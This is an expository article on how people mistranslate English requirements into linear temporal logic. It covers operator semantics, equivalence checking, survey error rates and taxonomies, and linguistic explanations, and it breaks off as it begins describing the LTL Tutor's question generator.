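# Errors in translating human intent into formal temporal specifications

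## What is a temporal specification, and when is it wrong?

A temporal specification states in a formal logic how a system must behave over time. For example, it might require that a lift eventually answer every call, or that a robot never leave the range of its wireless network. Once an engineer has written such a requirement as a formula, software can prove that a design meets it, generate a controller that meets it, or monitor a running system for violations. The standard logic is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Roboticists have since adopted it for planning, and it is also used to test web applications.

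All of these uses begin with a formula that somebody wrote, usually from a sentence of ordinary English. A formula can be grammatical, and every tool can process it without reporting an error, even though it describes behaviour its author didn't want. Even people trained in LTL often make this mistake on sentences of a dozen words.

### States, traces and operators

LTL describes a system through atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the red light is on" that the logic does not break down further. Each is true or false at any moment. A state is the set of atomic propositions that are true at one moment. A trace is an infinite sequence of states that represents one possible history of the system.

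Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers on their understanding of LTL. Most of their questions were about a panel with three lights, which also serves as the example here. The letters r, g and b stand for "red is on", "green is on" and "blue is on", so {r, b} is a state with red and blue on and green off, and {} is a state with every light off. In the trace {r} {} …, red is on in the first state and all the lights are off in every later state, because the dots mean that the last state written repeats forever.

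Every trace either satisfies a formula or does not. The signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) have their usual logical meanings. A formula without temporal operators constrains only the first state, so {r} {} … satisfies r whatever happens later. Constraining later states requires temporal operators, which are defined using suffixes. A suffix of a trace is what remains after dropping zero or more states from the front.

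| Operator | A trace satisfies it when | Example | Satisfies the example | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | every suffix satisfies φ | G r | {r} … | {r} {r} {} {r} … |
| F φ (eventually) | at least one suffix satisfies φ | F r | {} {} {r} {} … | {} … |
| X φ (next) | the suffix starting at the second state satisfies φ | X r | {} {r} {} … | {r} {} {r} … |
| φ U ψ (until) | some suffix satisfies ψ, and every suffix that starts earlier satisfies φ | r U b | {r} {r} {b} {} … | {r} {} {b} {} … |

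"Always" and "eventually" both include the present state. Until is the operator whose definition differs most from the English word. The formula r U b requires blue to come on at some point, so the trace {r} …, where red stays on forever and blue never comes on, violates it. Once blue comes on, red may go off or stay on. If blue is on in the first state, the formula holds even if red is never on. Weak until (W) does not require the right-hand side to become true, so {r} … satisfies r W b.

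Since φ and ψ can contain temporal operators themselves, short formulas can express intricate requirements. G(r → F b) means that whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. X G ¬r means that red is off from the second state onward. The order of operators matters. F G r requires that red stays on from some point onward, while G F r requires only that red is on infinitely often. A red light that blinks forever satisfies G F r but violates F G r.

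The logic does not specify where the states come from, and that choice can change what a formula means. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe a robot that moves between rooms. In their main construction, a new state begins only when an atomic proposition changes truth value, for instance when the robot crosses a doorway. They also mention another common construction, which records the propositions at fixed time intervals. They explain the formula G(kitchen → X room) as visiting the meeting room right after every visit to the kitchen. It means roughly that on the change-based trace, but on a trace with one state per second, it forbids the robot to spend two consecutive seconds in the kitchen.

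Two logics related to LTL come up often in the literature on specification errors. One is LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which has the same operators but is interpreted over traces that end, such as a program run or a test session. The same formula can mean something different in the two logics. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, give the example F G g, which requires green to stay on forever from some point on infinite traces, but only to be on in the last state on finite ones. Another of their formulas, G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)), describes on infinite traces a light that blinks forever once it has come on. No finite trace that contains a red state can satisfy it, because each red state must be followed by another two steps later.

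Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the operators "always", "eventually" and "until" to continuous signals, such as distance or speed, with numerical thresholds and explicit time limits. For example, it can require a robot to stay at least half a metre from any obstacle for the next ten seconds. STL also allows a graded score called robustness. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a common version in which a positive score means the specification is satisfied, a negative score means it is violated, and zero is inconclusive. The size of the score measures the margin.

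### What tools do with a formula

A model checker takes a formula and a model of a system, and searches for a trace that the system can produce but that violates the formula. If it finds one, it returns the trace as a counterexample. If no such trace exists, every possible run of the system satisfies the formula, which is what people mean when they say they have verified the system.

Tumova and colleagues define synthesis as the automated generation of a system or behaviour from a formal specification. When other people or machines can interfere, the generated controller has to satisfy the specification whatever they do. A specification is realizable if such a controller exists.

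Runtime monitoring checks the run in progress rather than every possible run. Quickstrom, a tool for testing web applications described in *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025), evaluates a temporal formula over a finite session. It reports failure if it finds a counterexample to something that should always hold, or if it cannot show that something that should happen did happen. The verdict is "false" whether the application or the formula is faulty. Wickström objects that the user gets this verdict, perhaps with a trace attached, and has to study the trace and the specification together to find out what went wrong.

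None of these tools has access to what the author meant. They take the formula as input and "blindly apply" it, as Greenman and colleagues put it in their 2022 survey. A wrong formula can therefore miss bugs or make them part of the requirements, a distinction Gordon (2025) draws in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*. A proof of the wrong formula is still valid, but it proves a property the author did not intend.

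### Comparing a formula with its intent

"Wrong" has a precise meaning here because a formula amounts to a set of traces. Write L(A) for the set of traces that satisfy the formula A. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses these sets to define the two basic relations between formulas. A and B are equivalent if L(A) = L(B), and A implies B if L(A) is a subset of L(B). Neither relation depends on how the formulas are written or how long they are.

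The intended property can also be treated as a set, containing the traces that the person who wrote the requirement would accept. A misformalization is a well-formed formula that accepts a different set. The formula is too weak if it accepts every intended trace and some others, and too strong if it accepts only some of the intended traces. If the two sets only partly overlap, the formula accepts some unintended traces and also rejects some intended ones. The sets can also have no traces in common, most obviously when the formula contradicts itself and accepts no trace.

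The tutorial by Tumova and colleagues contains a real case. Its sample specification requires the robot to avoid a floor coated with epoxy, but the printed formula for that part is ¬G epoxy, which means "not always on the epoxy". A robot that drives across the epoxy every day satisfies this formula as long as it is off the epoxy for one moment. The requirement in the text is G ¬epoxy, so the printed formula is too weak. The example doesn't reveal the error because the sample trajectory runs through the lab, the kitchen and the meeting room, never touches the epoxy, and satisfies both formulas.

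A computer can decide whether two formulas, A and B, accept the same traces. It searches for a trace that satisfies A ∧ ¬B, which A accepts and B rejects, and then for a trace that satisfies B ∧ ¬A. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. If only A ∧ ¬B has a satisfying trace, A is weaker than B. If both have one, each formula accepts a trace that the other rejects. A trace that only one of the formulas accepts is called a distinguishing trace.

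Duret-Lutz (2026), in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, sets out the procedure in code for Spot, an open-source toolkit for LTL. To check whether f accepts everything that g accepts, the program:

- translates ¬f and g each into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences;
- forms the product of the two machines, which accepts exactly the traces that both accept;
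- searches the product for an accepting run, and if there is none, concludes that f covers g.

The worked example compares G(p → F q) with G p → F q, which differ only in the placement of one bracket. The first requires q to hold at the same moment as each p or later. The second requires q only if p holds forever. Spot returns a description of the traces that separate them. One such trace is {} {p} {} …, in which p holds once and q never follows. This trace violates the first formula but satisfies the second, which has the misplaced bracket, because p does not hold throughout. Some tools combine the two searches into one. The procedure in *Temporal Answer Set Programming* (2020) does this with an equivalent check, also using an automaton from Spot, for whether any trace satisfies ¬(A ↔ B). The problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is hard in the worst case, but tools can solve it almost immediately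 for formulas of about a line.

The test compares two formulas, so it cannot compare a formula with an intention. Studies and benchmarks therefore have an expert write a reference formula, then test answers from other people or a language model against it. This works well as long as the reference formula is right, but that formula is itself someone's translation from English. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues quote the computer scientist Alan Perlis on this difficulty: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

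### "Exactly one state": one sentence, five formulas

Several studies have used the requirement "Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first," which is short and clear. A correct formula is (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r). It requires red to be off in every state before some state, on in that state, and off in every state after it. The formula fits "not necessarily the first" because red can also be on in the first state, in which case there are no earlier states to constrain. The other four formulas below look similar to this one.

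| Formula | Relation to the intent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | the same set of traces | no trace separates them |
| F(r ∧ X G ¬r) | too weak | accepts {r} {} {r} {} …, where red is on twice |
| r ∧ X G ¬r | too strong | rejects {} {r} {} …, where red is on once, in the second state |
| r ∧ F G ¬r | overlaps it | accepts {r} {r} {} … and rejects {} {r} {} … |
| (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r) | contradicts itself | accepts nothing: red would have to be on and off in the same state |

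F(r ∧ X G ¬r) is a common wrong answer in the surveys by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues. It requires red to be on in some state and to stay off afterwards. This correctly constrains what follows the last red state but doesn't restrict the states before it, so red may already have come on any number of times.

The formula r ∧ X G ¬r has no operator in front of r, so red must be on in the first state. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues set r ∧ F G ¬r beside the right formula when they discuss letting language models write LTL. This formula also requires red in the first state, and it has a second fault, because red must eventually go off for good but can be on in several states before then. The self-contradictory formula differs from the right one only in missing an X. "Always" includes the present, so r ∧ G ¬r requires red to be both on and off in the same state.

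Testing these formulas on the most obvious trace, {r} {} …, reveals very little, because the first four all accept it. The useful traces are the ones on which the formulas disagree, and these are less obvious. Two more traces are enough to tell all five formulas apart. The right formula and the too-weak one accept {} {r} {} …, and the rest reject it. The too-weak formula and the overlapping one accept {r} {} {r} {} …, and the right one rejects it.

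A correct formula can be written differently from the one in the table. For example, F r ∧ G(r → X G ¬r) requires that red be on at some step and that, whenever it is on, it be off at every later step. This formula accepts exactly the same traces as the one in the table, but a grader who compared text instead of trace sets would mark it wrong.

Wrong answers vary just as much. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) used this sentence to test a tool for choosing between formulas. They gave the tool one right formula and eight wrong ones, all written by people trained in LTL in earlier surveys. The participants judged example traces and never saw the formulas. Of the eight wrong formulas, five are too weak, one is too strong, one partly overlaps the intent, and one has no trace in common with it. One of the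 weak ones is G(r → X G ¬r), which is the correct formula above without its F r. It limits red to at most one state, so it accepts a panel that stays dark forever. The formula with no trace in common with the intent is F r → G ¬r. It requires that if red is ever on, red is never on, so only the dark panel satisfies it. The formula that is too strong is G(F r → X G ¬r) ∧ F r. It is equivalent to r ∧ X G ¬r, though this is hard to see from the formula. Red must come on at some point, which means it must be off from the second state onward, so it can only be on in the first.

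Specialists can misjudge formulas of this size too. In their 2022 paper, Greenman and colleagues mention G r U ¬r as a frequent wrong answer and describe it as unsatisfiable. It is satisfiable, because if red is off in the first state, the right-hand side of the until holds immediately and the left-hand side doesn't need to hold at all. The whole formula means the same as ¬r, which an equivalence test quickly confirms.

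### Wrong translations and wrong wishes

A specification can also fail because its author wanted the wrong thing. Suppose the owner of a building asks that whenever somebody presses the call button, the lift eventually arrive at that floor, and an engineer faithfully translates this as G(call → F arrive). If the owner did not consider that lifts should stop answering calls during a fire, the request itself is wrong, and comparing it with the formula will not reveal the error. Researchers who study misformalization take what the author wants as given and examine whether the formula captures it.

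The line between the two is not sharp. "Eventually" in LTL has no deadline, so G(call → F arrive) accepts a trace in which the lift arrives a week after the call. The owner would reject that trace, so by the definition above the formula is a misformalization, even though it follows the owner's words exactly. Meaning can be lost when the owner puts the wish into a sentence, as well as when someone translates the sentence into a formula. The studies mostly hold the sentence fixed and measure the second loss, which is easier to measure.

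A single sentence may have more than one reasonable reading. Greenman and colleagues used the phrase "Blue will turn on" and expected the formula F b, which means that blue is on now or later. Some respondents also required blue to be off at the start and come on afterwards. The researchers coded these answers as a reasonable variant and reworded their questions for the next round. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) instead aims for a translation into STL that preserves the ambiguity of the original instruction.

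Sometimes the user has no settled intent to translate. Prasad and colleagues point out that a request for a pattern matching the countries of "North America" has no canonical answer, however good the translator, until somebody decides whether to include the Caribbean. In their tool, a user accepts or rejects example behaviours, and each verdict counts for or against the candidate formulas. The process can end with no candidate left. This may be because the user misclassified an example, none of the candidates was right, or the user's judgements are inconsistent. In the last case, no set of traces matches everything the user has said, so the user has to decide what the system should do before anyone can call a formula right or wrong.

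## How often do people write the wrong formula, and in what ways?

The best figures on human error in LTL come from two surveys by overlapping teams. In the 2022 survey, students translating one-sentence requirements into LTL got 47% of their formulas wrong, and researchers with some LTL experience got 28% wrong. In the 2024 survey, attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logic got 34% wrong. Nearly all the sentences were about a panel with three lights or a locomotive with three features.

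### Four rounds with students and researchers

*Little Tricky Logic*, the 2022 survey by Greenman and colleagues, began with a research talk in which a roboticist introduced LTL to an audience that already knew some of it. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Two of the authors were in the room and wondered how common such unnoticed mistakes were, so the team ran four rounds of surveys over two years.

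| Round | Participants | Preparation | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, spring 2020 | 90 students in an applied logic course | two lectures and a lab session | up to ten in each direction of translation |
| 2, spring 2021 | 57 students, next run of the course | four lectures, a lab and two assignments | 19 |
| 3, summer 2021 | 29 researchers, mostly in formal methods or AI | some earlier exposure to LTL | 9, picked at random from the round 2 pool |
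| 4, spring 2022 | 11 students, third run of the course | much the same as round 2 | 19, thinking aloud on a video call |

The team used round 1 to find questions that people get wrong, because experts who write tests tend to overlook what learners find hard. Students wrote 177 questions for each other and gave nearly 1,800 answers on Quizius, a system that shows questions more often if they are already producing disagreement. One researcher went through the answers to the most-shown questions and listed 15 suspected misconceptions, some of which later rounds did not support.

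From round 2 onward, participants wrote formulas for English sentences, described formulas in English, and judged whether a given trace satisfies a given formula. The team added the trace task after round 1 because a description may not show how its writer understands the formula. For example, "red is on until green is on" translates r U g word by word, without showing what the writer thinks "until" requires.

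There were five sentences to translate into LTL. Students had submitted three of them in round 1, including the "exactly one state" sentence.

| Requirement | A correct formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever red is on, it is off one state later and on again two states later | G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)) |
| Exactly one state has red on, whether it is the first or a later one | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) |
| Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) |
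| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r → F b) |
| Red is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off | r U G ¬r |

In rounds 2 and 4, a program checked whether each formula was semantically equivalent to the right answer. The researchers in round 3 could use any notation, and the team graded their formulas by hand.

| Share of wrong answers | Round 2, students | Round 3, researchers | Round 4, students |
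|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

Judging traces was easier still. The coders found errors in 64 of 513 answers (about 12%) in round 2, 4 of 116 (about 3%) in round 3 and 14 of 99 (about 14%) in round 4.

People were wrong about twice as often when they wrote formulas as when they described them. I would expect some gap even if people understood LTL equally well in both directions, because writing a formula is the stricter task.

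A formula is wrong if it gives the wrong result on even one of infinitely many traces, while a trace question covers only one trace and a loose English description can pass as correct. The gap between these tasks still matters in practice, because anyone who wants to verify a system has to write the formula first.

### Five more data sets, mostly on finite traces

The 2024 survey by Greenman and colleagues covers more than 3,000 answers in five data sets. Two sets come from successive classes on autonomous agents at a UK university, and one comes from the symposium. These three groups took a test that contrasts LTL with LTLf, its finite-trace version, and usually had to give one answer for each logic. The other two sets come from a US course on embedded systems, where students took a short introductory test after reading the textbook and a lightly revised version of the 2022 test after one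 lecture on LTL.

| | UK class, 2023 | UK class, 2024 | Symposium | US class, before lecture | US class, after lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 22 | 18 | 24 | 31 | 24 |
| Answers | 1,132 | 693 | 455 | 403 | 456 |
| Wrong: write a formula | 21% | 25% | 34% | 66% | 63% |
| Wrong: describe a formula | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% | 39% |
| Wrong: match a trace | 2% | 3% | 8% | 27% | 20% |
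| Wrong: explain a mismatch | 20% | 4% | 22% | not asked | not asked |
| Wrong: check an equation | 7% | 7% | 21% | not asked | not asked |

Two of the tasks were new. In "explain a mismatch", respondents explained why a finite trace violates a formula. The 2023 class had to choose among fixed explanations, two of which could reasonably apply, and this probably accounts for much of its 20%. In "check an equation", respondents decided whether a law of LTL also holds on finite traces. For example, ¬X a and X ¬a are equivalent in LTL, but in the last state of a finite trace, which has no next state, ¬X a is true and X ¬a is false.

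Writing formulas produced the highest error rate in every group. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because the questions differed. The symposium attendees did worse than the UK students on every task, but the students had just had a lecture on LTLf and did the test as homework. The attendees had 15 minutes on the first day of the event and no explanation of the logic. Ten finished in that time, and the rest finished later. Eleven attendees said they knew LTLf specifically. The attendees' 34% comes from 32 wrong formulas.

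Three groups of students answered nearly the same questions, from either the 2022 LTL test or a light revision of it. The 2023 UK class got 92% of all answers right, the 57 students in round 2 got about 76%, and the US embedded systems class got 64%. Error rates therefore depend heavily on who takes the test and how they prepared.

### What the wrong formulas look like

Two researchers on the 2022 survey developed a code book of eleven labels for classifying the errors and substantially revised it 18 times. In a final test, they each labeled 28 formulas and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The 2024 team added six labels and reached 0.79 and 0.83 on smaller samples. One wrong answer can have several labels. The table applies the main labels to the panel of lights.

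| Error | Requirement | Right | Wrong | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing always | Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | G(r → F b) | r → F b | accepts {} {r} {} … |
| Missing eventually | Red is on at some point | F r | r | rejects {} {r} {} … |
| Wrong state index | Red is on until blue comes on, and green is on at that moment or later | r U (b ∧ F g) | (r U b) ∧ F g | accepts {r, g} {b} {} … |
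| Wrong quantifier | Red is on until blue comes on | r U b | (G r) U b | rejects {r} {b} {} … |
| Weak until | Red is on until blue comes on, if it ever does | r W b | r U b | rejects {r} … |
| Exclusive until | Red is on until blue comes on, and is off at that moment | r U (¬r ∧ b) | r U b | accepts {r} {r, b} … |
| Spreading next | Red is never on for three states in a row | G ¬(r ∧ X r ∧ X X r) | G ¬X X X r | accepts {r} {r} {r} {} … |

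**Missing always**, or leaving out a needed always operator (G), was the most common error when people wrote formulas in the 2022 survey. The coders found it 47 times in round 2, in about a third of the wrong formulas, then 7 times in round 3 and 10 times in round 4. In every round, at least one person made this error on each sentence. Sometimes the missing operator belongs inside the formula, as when someone writes G(r → b) instead of G(r → G b). In the US class, the error appeared in 23 of 41 wrong formulas before the lecture and 23 of 76 after it. It appeared in only 2 of the 32 wrong formulas from the symposium, but several sentences in that test, such as "Blue is on in at least two states", don't need an always at the front.

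People make the same error when they read formulas, adding an always that is not there. The formula r → X X X r requires only that if red is on in the first state, it is on again in the fourth. Four researchers and four of the students who thought aloud read it as a rule for all times. A code reviewer may therefore miss a missing always by mentally supplying it.

**Missing constraints on earlier states** came next. The typical case is F(r ∧ X G ¬r), which is too weak to express "exactly one state". Greenman and colleagues suspect that people imagine an "eager" eventually that stops at the first red state, which would make the formula correct. Four of the researchers' formulas fit this explanation, and 12 students in round 2 and three in round 4 made the same error. It also appears in 24 answers to the 2024 survey, eight of them from the symposium. These answers come from only 14 people, because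 most gave the same wrong formula for both logics.

One attempt to constrain the earlier states was ((¬r) U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r). The 2022 paper explains that its two halves can refer to different red states, but the formula is even weaker than that. Any state with red off makes r → X G ¬r true, so the second half only requires red to be off at some point, and the whole formula means F r ∧ F ¬r. A panel where red comes on in the second state and stays on satisfies it. The code book makes a similar mistake when it lists F x as a wrong answer where (¬x) U x was expected. The two are equivalent, because x is false in every state before the first one where it holds.

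**Wrong state index** means putting a correct condition at the wrong moment. Some people wrote r ∧ b for "red and then blue" instead of r ∧ X b. More often, they assumed that the right-hand side of an implication applies to the next state. The label appears 17 times among the written formulas of 2022 and 24 times among the descriptions. The paper calls it the most common error in descriptions, although its table lists 34 cases of weak until.

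**Wrong quantifier** usually meant an extra operator, as in (G r) U b. The G applies to the rest of the trace, not just the part before blue comes on, so red has to stay on forever unless blue is on at the start. The 2024 survey gives a separate label to formulas such as (G g) U (G ¬g), written to mean "green is on for zero or more states, then goes off and stays off". This formula is equivalent to G ¬g, so green can never be on, though it sounds right when read aloud. Only five answers have this label.

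**Missing eventually** was less frequent than missing always in the 2022 formulas, with 13 cases against 64. But it was one of the more frequent errors in the finite-trace data, mostly in descriptions. Some of the cases in the trace task may instead have occurred because respondents thought they could skip the start of the trace.

People make the **weak until** and **exclusive until** errors mainly when reading formulas. Half of the students in round 2, nine of the 11 in round 4, and two researchers believed at some point that r U b can hold without blue ever coming on. Yet the coders found weak until in only two written formulas, and exclusive until in none. These low counts are weak evidence that people can write until correctly, because many of their other errors also involved it. The test sentences also gave exclusive until little chance to appear. In a talk, Prasad and colleagues use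 the sentence "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination", which most people would take to mean that the motor then stops. The formula on U dest allows it to keep running.

**Spreading next** is the mistaken belief that X X X r constrains every state up to the fourth, rather than only the fourth. Eleven answers from the US class gave G ¬X X X r for "red is never on for three states in a row". This formula forbids red from the fourth state onward and allows it in the first three, so it rejects some traces that satisfy the sentence and accepts some that violate it. The 2022 team suspected this error after round 1 but dropped it for lack of support. All 23 cases in the 2024 data come from beginners, and the finite-trace test did not include the sentence that produced these eleven answers.

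**Length errors** arise only on finite traces. Respondents described r ∧ ¬X b as "red is on in the first state and blue is off in the second", but a trace with a single red state also satisfies the formula. When writing formulas, nine answers used weak next, which is true when no next state exists, to translate a sentence that described blue as on in the first state, off in the second and alternating after that. The sentence required at least two states, but the formula accepted a trace with one blue state. A related error is applying a finite-trace idea to infinite traces. Six answers gave F G g as the LTL formula for "green is on in the final state", though an infinite trace has no final state.

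Some labels rest on very few examples. The 2024 survey has one for people who expect G to apply, skip a few states and apply again, and all four of its examples came from two people. An example is the self-contradictory formula G(b ∧ X ¬b) for a blinking light. In the same data, 96 wrong answers fit no label, often because they contained several errors.

### Mistakes and misconceptions

The labels describe answers, and an answer can be wrong for many reasons. Greenman and colleagues call any error a mistake and reserve "misconception" for a wrong idea about the subject. A student might leave out a G because they are tired, or because they think that r → F b already applies at all times. Only the second reason is a misconception, and a student who has it will probably make the same mistake again. A second reader can catch a slip, but may miss an error that comes from a misconception they share.

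The written answers alone often don't show whether an error is a mere mistake, so the team asked the students in round 4 to explain their reasoning aloud. One likely mistake involves the formula G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)), which eight people described as "red blinks forever", although a panel that stays dark also satisfies it. The team suspects that these people thought only of traces that fit their first impression, and might have noticed the error if the survey had asked for one satisfying and one violating trace.

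People who misunderstand an operator can also write correct formulas. For "red is on until blue comes on", someone might write (r U b) ∧ F b, which is equivalent to r U b and so passes an equivalence test. But the F b is redundant, and the person may have added it because they believe that U does not guarantee blue. On the next requirement, the same person may use a plain U where only W is right. The team found some answers of this kind in spot checks but did not count them systematically, so the surveys may understate how many people misunderstand the operators.

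### How much weight the figures can bear

Some of the "wrong" formulas were reasonable variants, such as the off-to-on reading of "turn on". The coders found 18 of these in round 2, and counting them as right would lower the error rate from 47% to about 41%. After the team reworded the questions, only one such answer appeared in round 3 and none in round 4. The error rate in round 4 was again 47%, so ambiguous wording can't explain most of the errors.

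The notation caused other errors. Students in round 2 used Electrum, a modelling language in which the next operator was called "after". Some wrote "Red after (not Red)", as one would in English. Electrum silently inserted an "and" between "Red" and "after", so the formula meant "red is on, and red is off in the next state". The team renamed the operator for later students, and the maintainers of Alloy, the language that Electrum extends, agreed to stop inserting "and" at ordinary spaces.

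The figures for researchers are based on few answers. Each researcher in round 3 wrote two formulas, for 58 in total. Even if those answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 28% would run from about 18% to 40%. The symposium attendees also saw random subsets of the questions, and one author graded the 2024 answers by hand, without an automatic equivalence check. These data are good evidence that experienced people make such errors, but they give only a rough estimate of how often.

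It is harder to say whether the surveys overstate or understate the errors in real projects. Students got full credit for an honest attempt, so they had little reason to check their work, and the round 2 instructions told them to check only the syntax of their formulas, not the meaning. A working engineer could run a tool that would immediately expose a self-contradictory formula like G(b ∧ X ¬b). The tool would help much less with a missing "always", because a system that satisfies the weaker formula produces no counterexample. But real requirements are longer and involve more propositions than sentences about three lights, and both teams expect more errors there, though neither survey tested this.

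The closest thing to a replication, *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025), comes from largely the same group. It reports that about 254 users of a teaching website got 23% of 2,261 multiple-choice questions wrong. Leaving out the *always* operator (G) was again the most common error, at 29% of the wrong answers. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the website takes its wrong options from the existing catalogue, so errors outside that catalogue can't show up. The website also gives more formulas containing G to users who seem to have trouble with this error.

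## Why do these mistakes happen, and do teaching and templates prevent them?

There are two competing explanations for these mistakes. According to *Little Tricky Logic*, many people misunderstand the logic, for instance by thinking that r U b ("red until blue") can hold even if blue never comes on. Gordon suspects that the mistakes come from English instead. Ordinary sentences imply a lot about time, and people may leave the implied part out of their formulas even if they know what every operator does.

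The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. Teaching should correct wrong ideas about operators. If the errors come from the English, it may help more to let people choose from fixed sentence templates that software translates into logic.

### What English leaves unsaid

Most readers take "The operator pressed reset and the alarm stopped" to mean that the alarm stopped after the reset. The word "and" doesn't state this order, since a speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction. Linguists call such an implied meaning an implicature, and their standard test for one is whether a speaker can cancel it in this way. LTL has no implicatures, so an author who wants a blue light to come on after a red one has to write an X or an F.

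Gordon applied this idea to the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the 2022 survey. Before those rounds, the survey team had reworded the sentences that proved ambiguous. For each formula, Gordon asked whether its writer might have made a different choice about which unstated meanings to write down. Four kinds of unstated meaning came up more than once. The last two columns give the number of answers of each kind, with some answers counted twice.

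| Unstated meaning | Wrong formula | Corrected formula | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence describes a habit | r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r) | G(r → (X ¬r ∧ X X r)) | 8 | 10 |
| "And" means "and then" | (¬r) U (r ∧ G ¬r) | (¬r) U (r ∧ X G ¬r) | 3 | 0 |
| "If" means "if, then afterwards" | ((¬r) U r) ∧ G(r → G ¬r) | ((¬r) U r) ∧ G(r → X G ¬r) | 0 | 2 |
| Each clause moves the story forward | F r → X(¬r ∧ X r) | G(r → X(¬r ∧ X r)) | 2 | 0 |

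Linguists call a sentence habitual if it describes something that happens repeatedly. "The door will open when you approach" can be habitual, or it can be a prediction about one visit. This ambiguity is a linguistic explanation for the missing "always" error, in which someone means the habitual reading but writes a formula that covers only one visit.

The people who wrote r ∧ G ¬r and r → G ¬r seem to have expected G ¬r to apply one step after r, as it often would in English. It applies from the same state as r, so it contradicts r in both formulas.

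The narrative example is F r → X(¬r ∧ X r). In a story, "next" would count from the moment red comes on, but the outer X in this formula counts from the first state. The formula therefore rejects a light that is off in the first state and blinks from the second onward, although this light meets the requirement.

Gordon concludes that these four phenomena could explain 12 of the 25 student mistakes and 12 of the 15 expert mistakes. In 23 of these 24 answers, the writer left out something that the English conveys. The remaining answer, by an expert, adds a meaning that the English sentence was not meant to convey.

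### How far the linguistic explanation goes

These counts cover mistakes that English could explain, but they don't establish that it caused them. Gordon did all the coding alone and drew the categories from the same 40 answers they are meant to explain. A second pass several weeks later split one category in two and removed one label. The study has no comparison group to show how often a linguistic explanation would also fit formulas that went wrong for other reasons, and Gordon accepts that some of the mistakes may be random slips. The figure for experts may also be slightly too high. Gordon's table lists four affected expert answers for the fifth sentence but assigns only two labels to them, so the labels cover at most 10 of the 15 mistakes.

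Habits account for 18 of the 25 labels, but a wrong idea about the logic would explain those answers equally well. Seven of the 18 concern the two sentences that begin with "whenever", which is hard to read as referring to a single occasion. Gordon notes that it can be read that way, as in "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge", but that reading would be odd in a sentence about a panel of lights.

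The two explanations also overlap. Someone who thinks ∧ means "and then" has a wrong idea about the logic, even if the idea comes from English. The survey's notation may have encouraged such misreadings, since most participants typed words such as "implies" instead of symbols.

Tasks without an English sentence are a better test of whether people understand the logic itself. The researchers in the 2022 survey were wrong about 3% of the time when they judged traces against formulas, and about 28% of the time when they translated sentences. Trace questions are easier, but a gap this large suggests that most of these researchers knew the operators and had trouble with the translation. Students did worse than the researchers on traces, so misconceptions about the logic probably play a larger part in their mistakes.

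### Words with more than one reading

Some requirements are ambiguous even to a careful reader. "Turns on" describes a change and "is on" describes a state, but people often use one for the other. In the slides for their tutoring system, Prasad and colleagues translate "The blue light turns on exactly once" as (¬b) U (b ∧ X G ¬b), which requires the light to be on in exactly one state. A light switched on at dusk and off at dawn has also turned on once, but the formula rejects it if the night lasts longer than one state. The formula (¬b) U (b ∧ (b W G ¬b)) allows the light to stay on. Both formulas also accept a light that is on at the start, which some readers would say never turned on.

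"Unless" has at least two temporal readings. Take "The motor runs unless somebody presses stop":

- G(¬stop → on) requires the motor to run at every moment when nobody is pressing the button.
- on W stop requires it to run up to the first press and requires nothing afterwards. Some textbooks call the W operator "unless".

If somebody taps the button once and the motor stays off, the trace is {on} {stop} {} …, which only the second formula accepts. Neither formula requires the motor to stop when somebody presses the button, though most people would expect that too.

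"Until" causes similar trouble. In their talk, Prasad and colleagues contrast the sentence about the robot's motor, which people expect to stop on arrival, with "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full". Nobody takes this to mean that the robot must leave as soon as the battery is full. A plain until therefore fits the dock sentence, but the motor sentence needs on U (¬on ∧ dest). But if the charger is broken and the robot waits forever, most people would say it has obeyed, so the dock sentence arguably needs a weak until instead.

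It can also be unclear how much of the trace an "until" covers. The talk translates the motor sentence as G(on U (¬on ∧ dest)) and treats the version without G as a missing-always mistake. But the version without G seems better for a robot that makes a single trip. Suppose the robot arrives, its motor stops, and somebody carries it away. The trace {on} {dest} {} … fits the sentence, but it violates the version with G because in the third state the motor is off somewhere other than the destination. The sentence leaves unclear whether "always" covers one trip or every trip, the same ambiguity that Gordon finds in habitual sentences.

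### Teaching people their likely mistakes

An ordinary lecture may not help much. In the US embedded systems class, the error rate for writing formulas barely fell after a lecture on LTL, although the two tests had different questions.

The LTL Tutor, the teaching website by Prasad and colleagues, gives learners practice that targets specific misconceptions. It generates a multiple-choice question as follows:

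1. A random generator produces a correct formula with at most four atomic propositions, such as G(e → F h). Here e means that the engine is on and h that the headlight is on.
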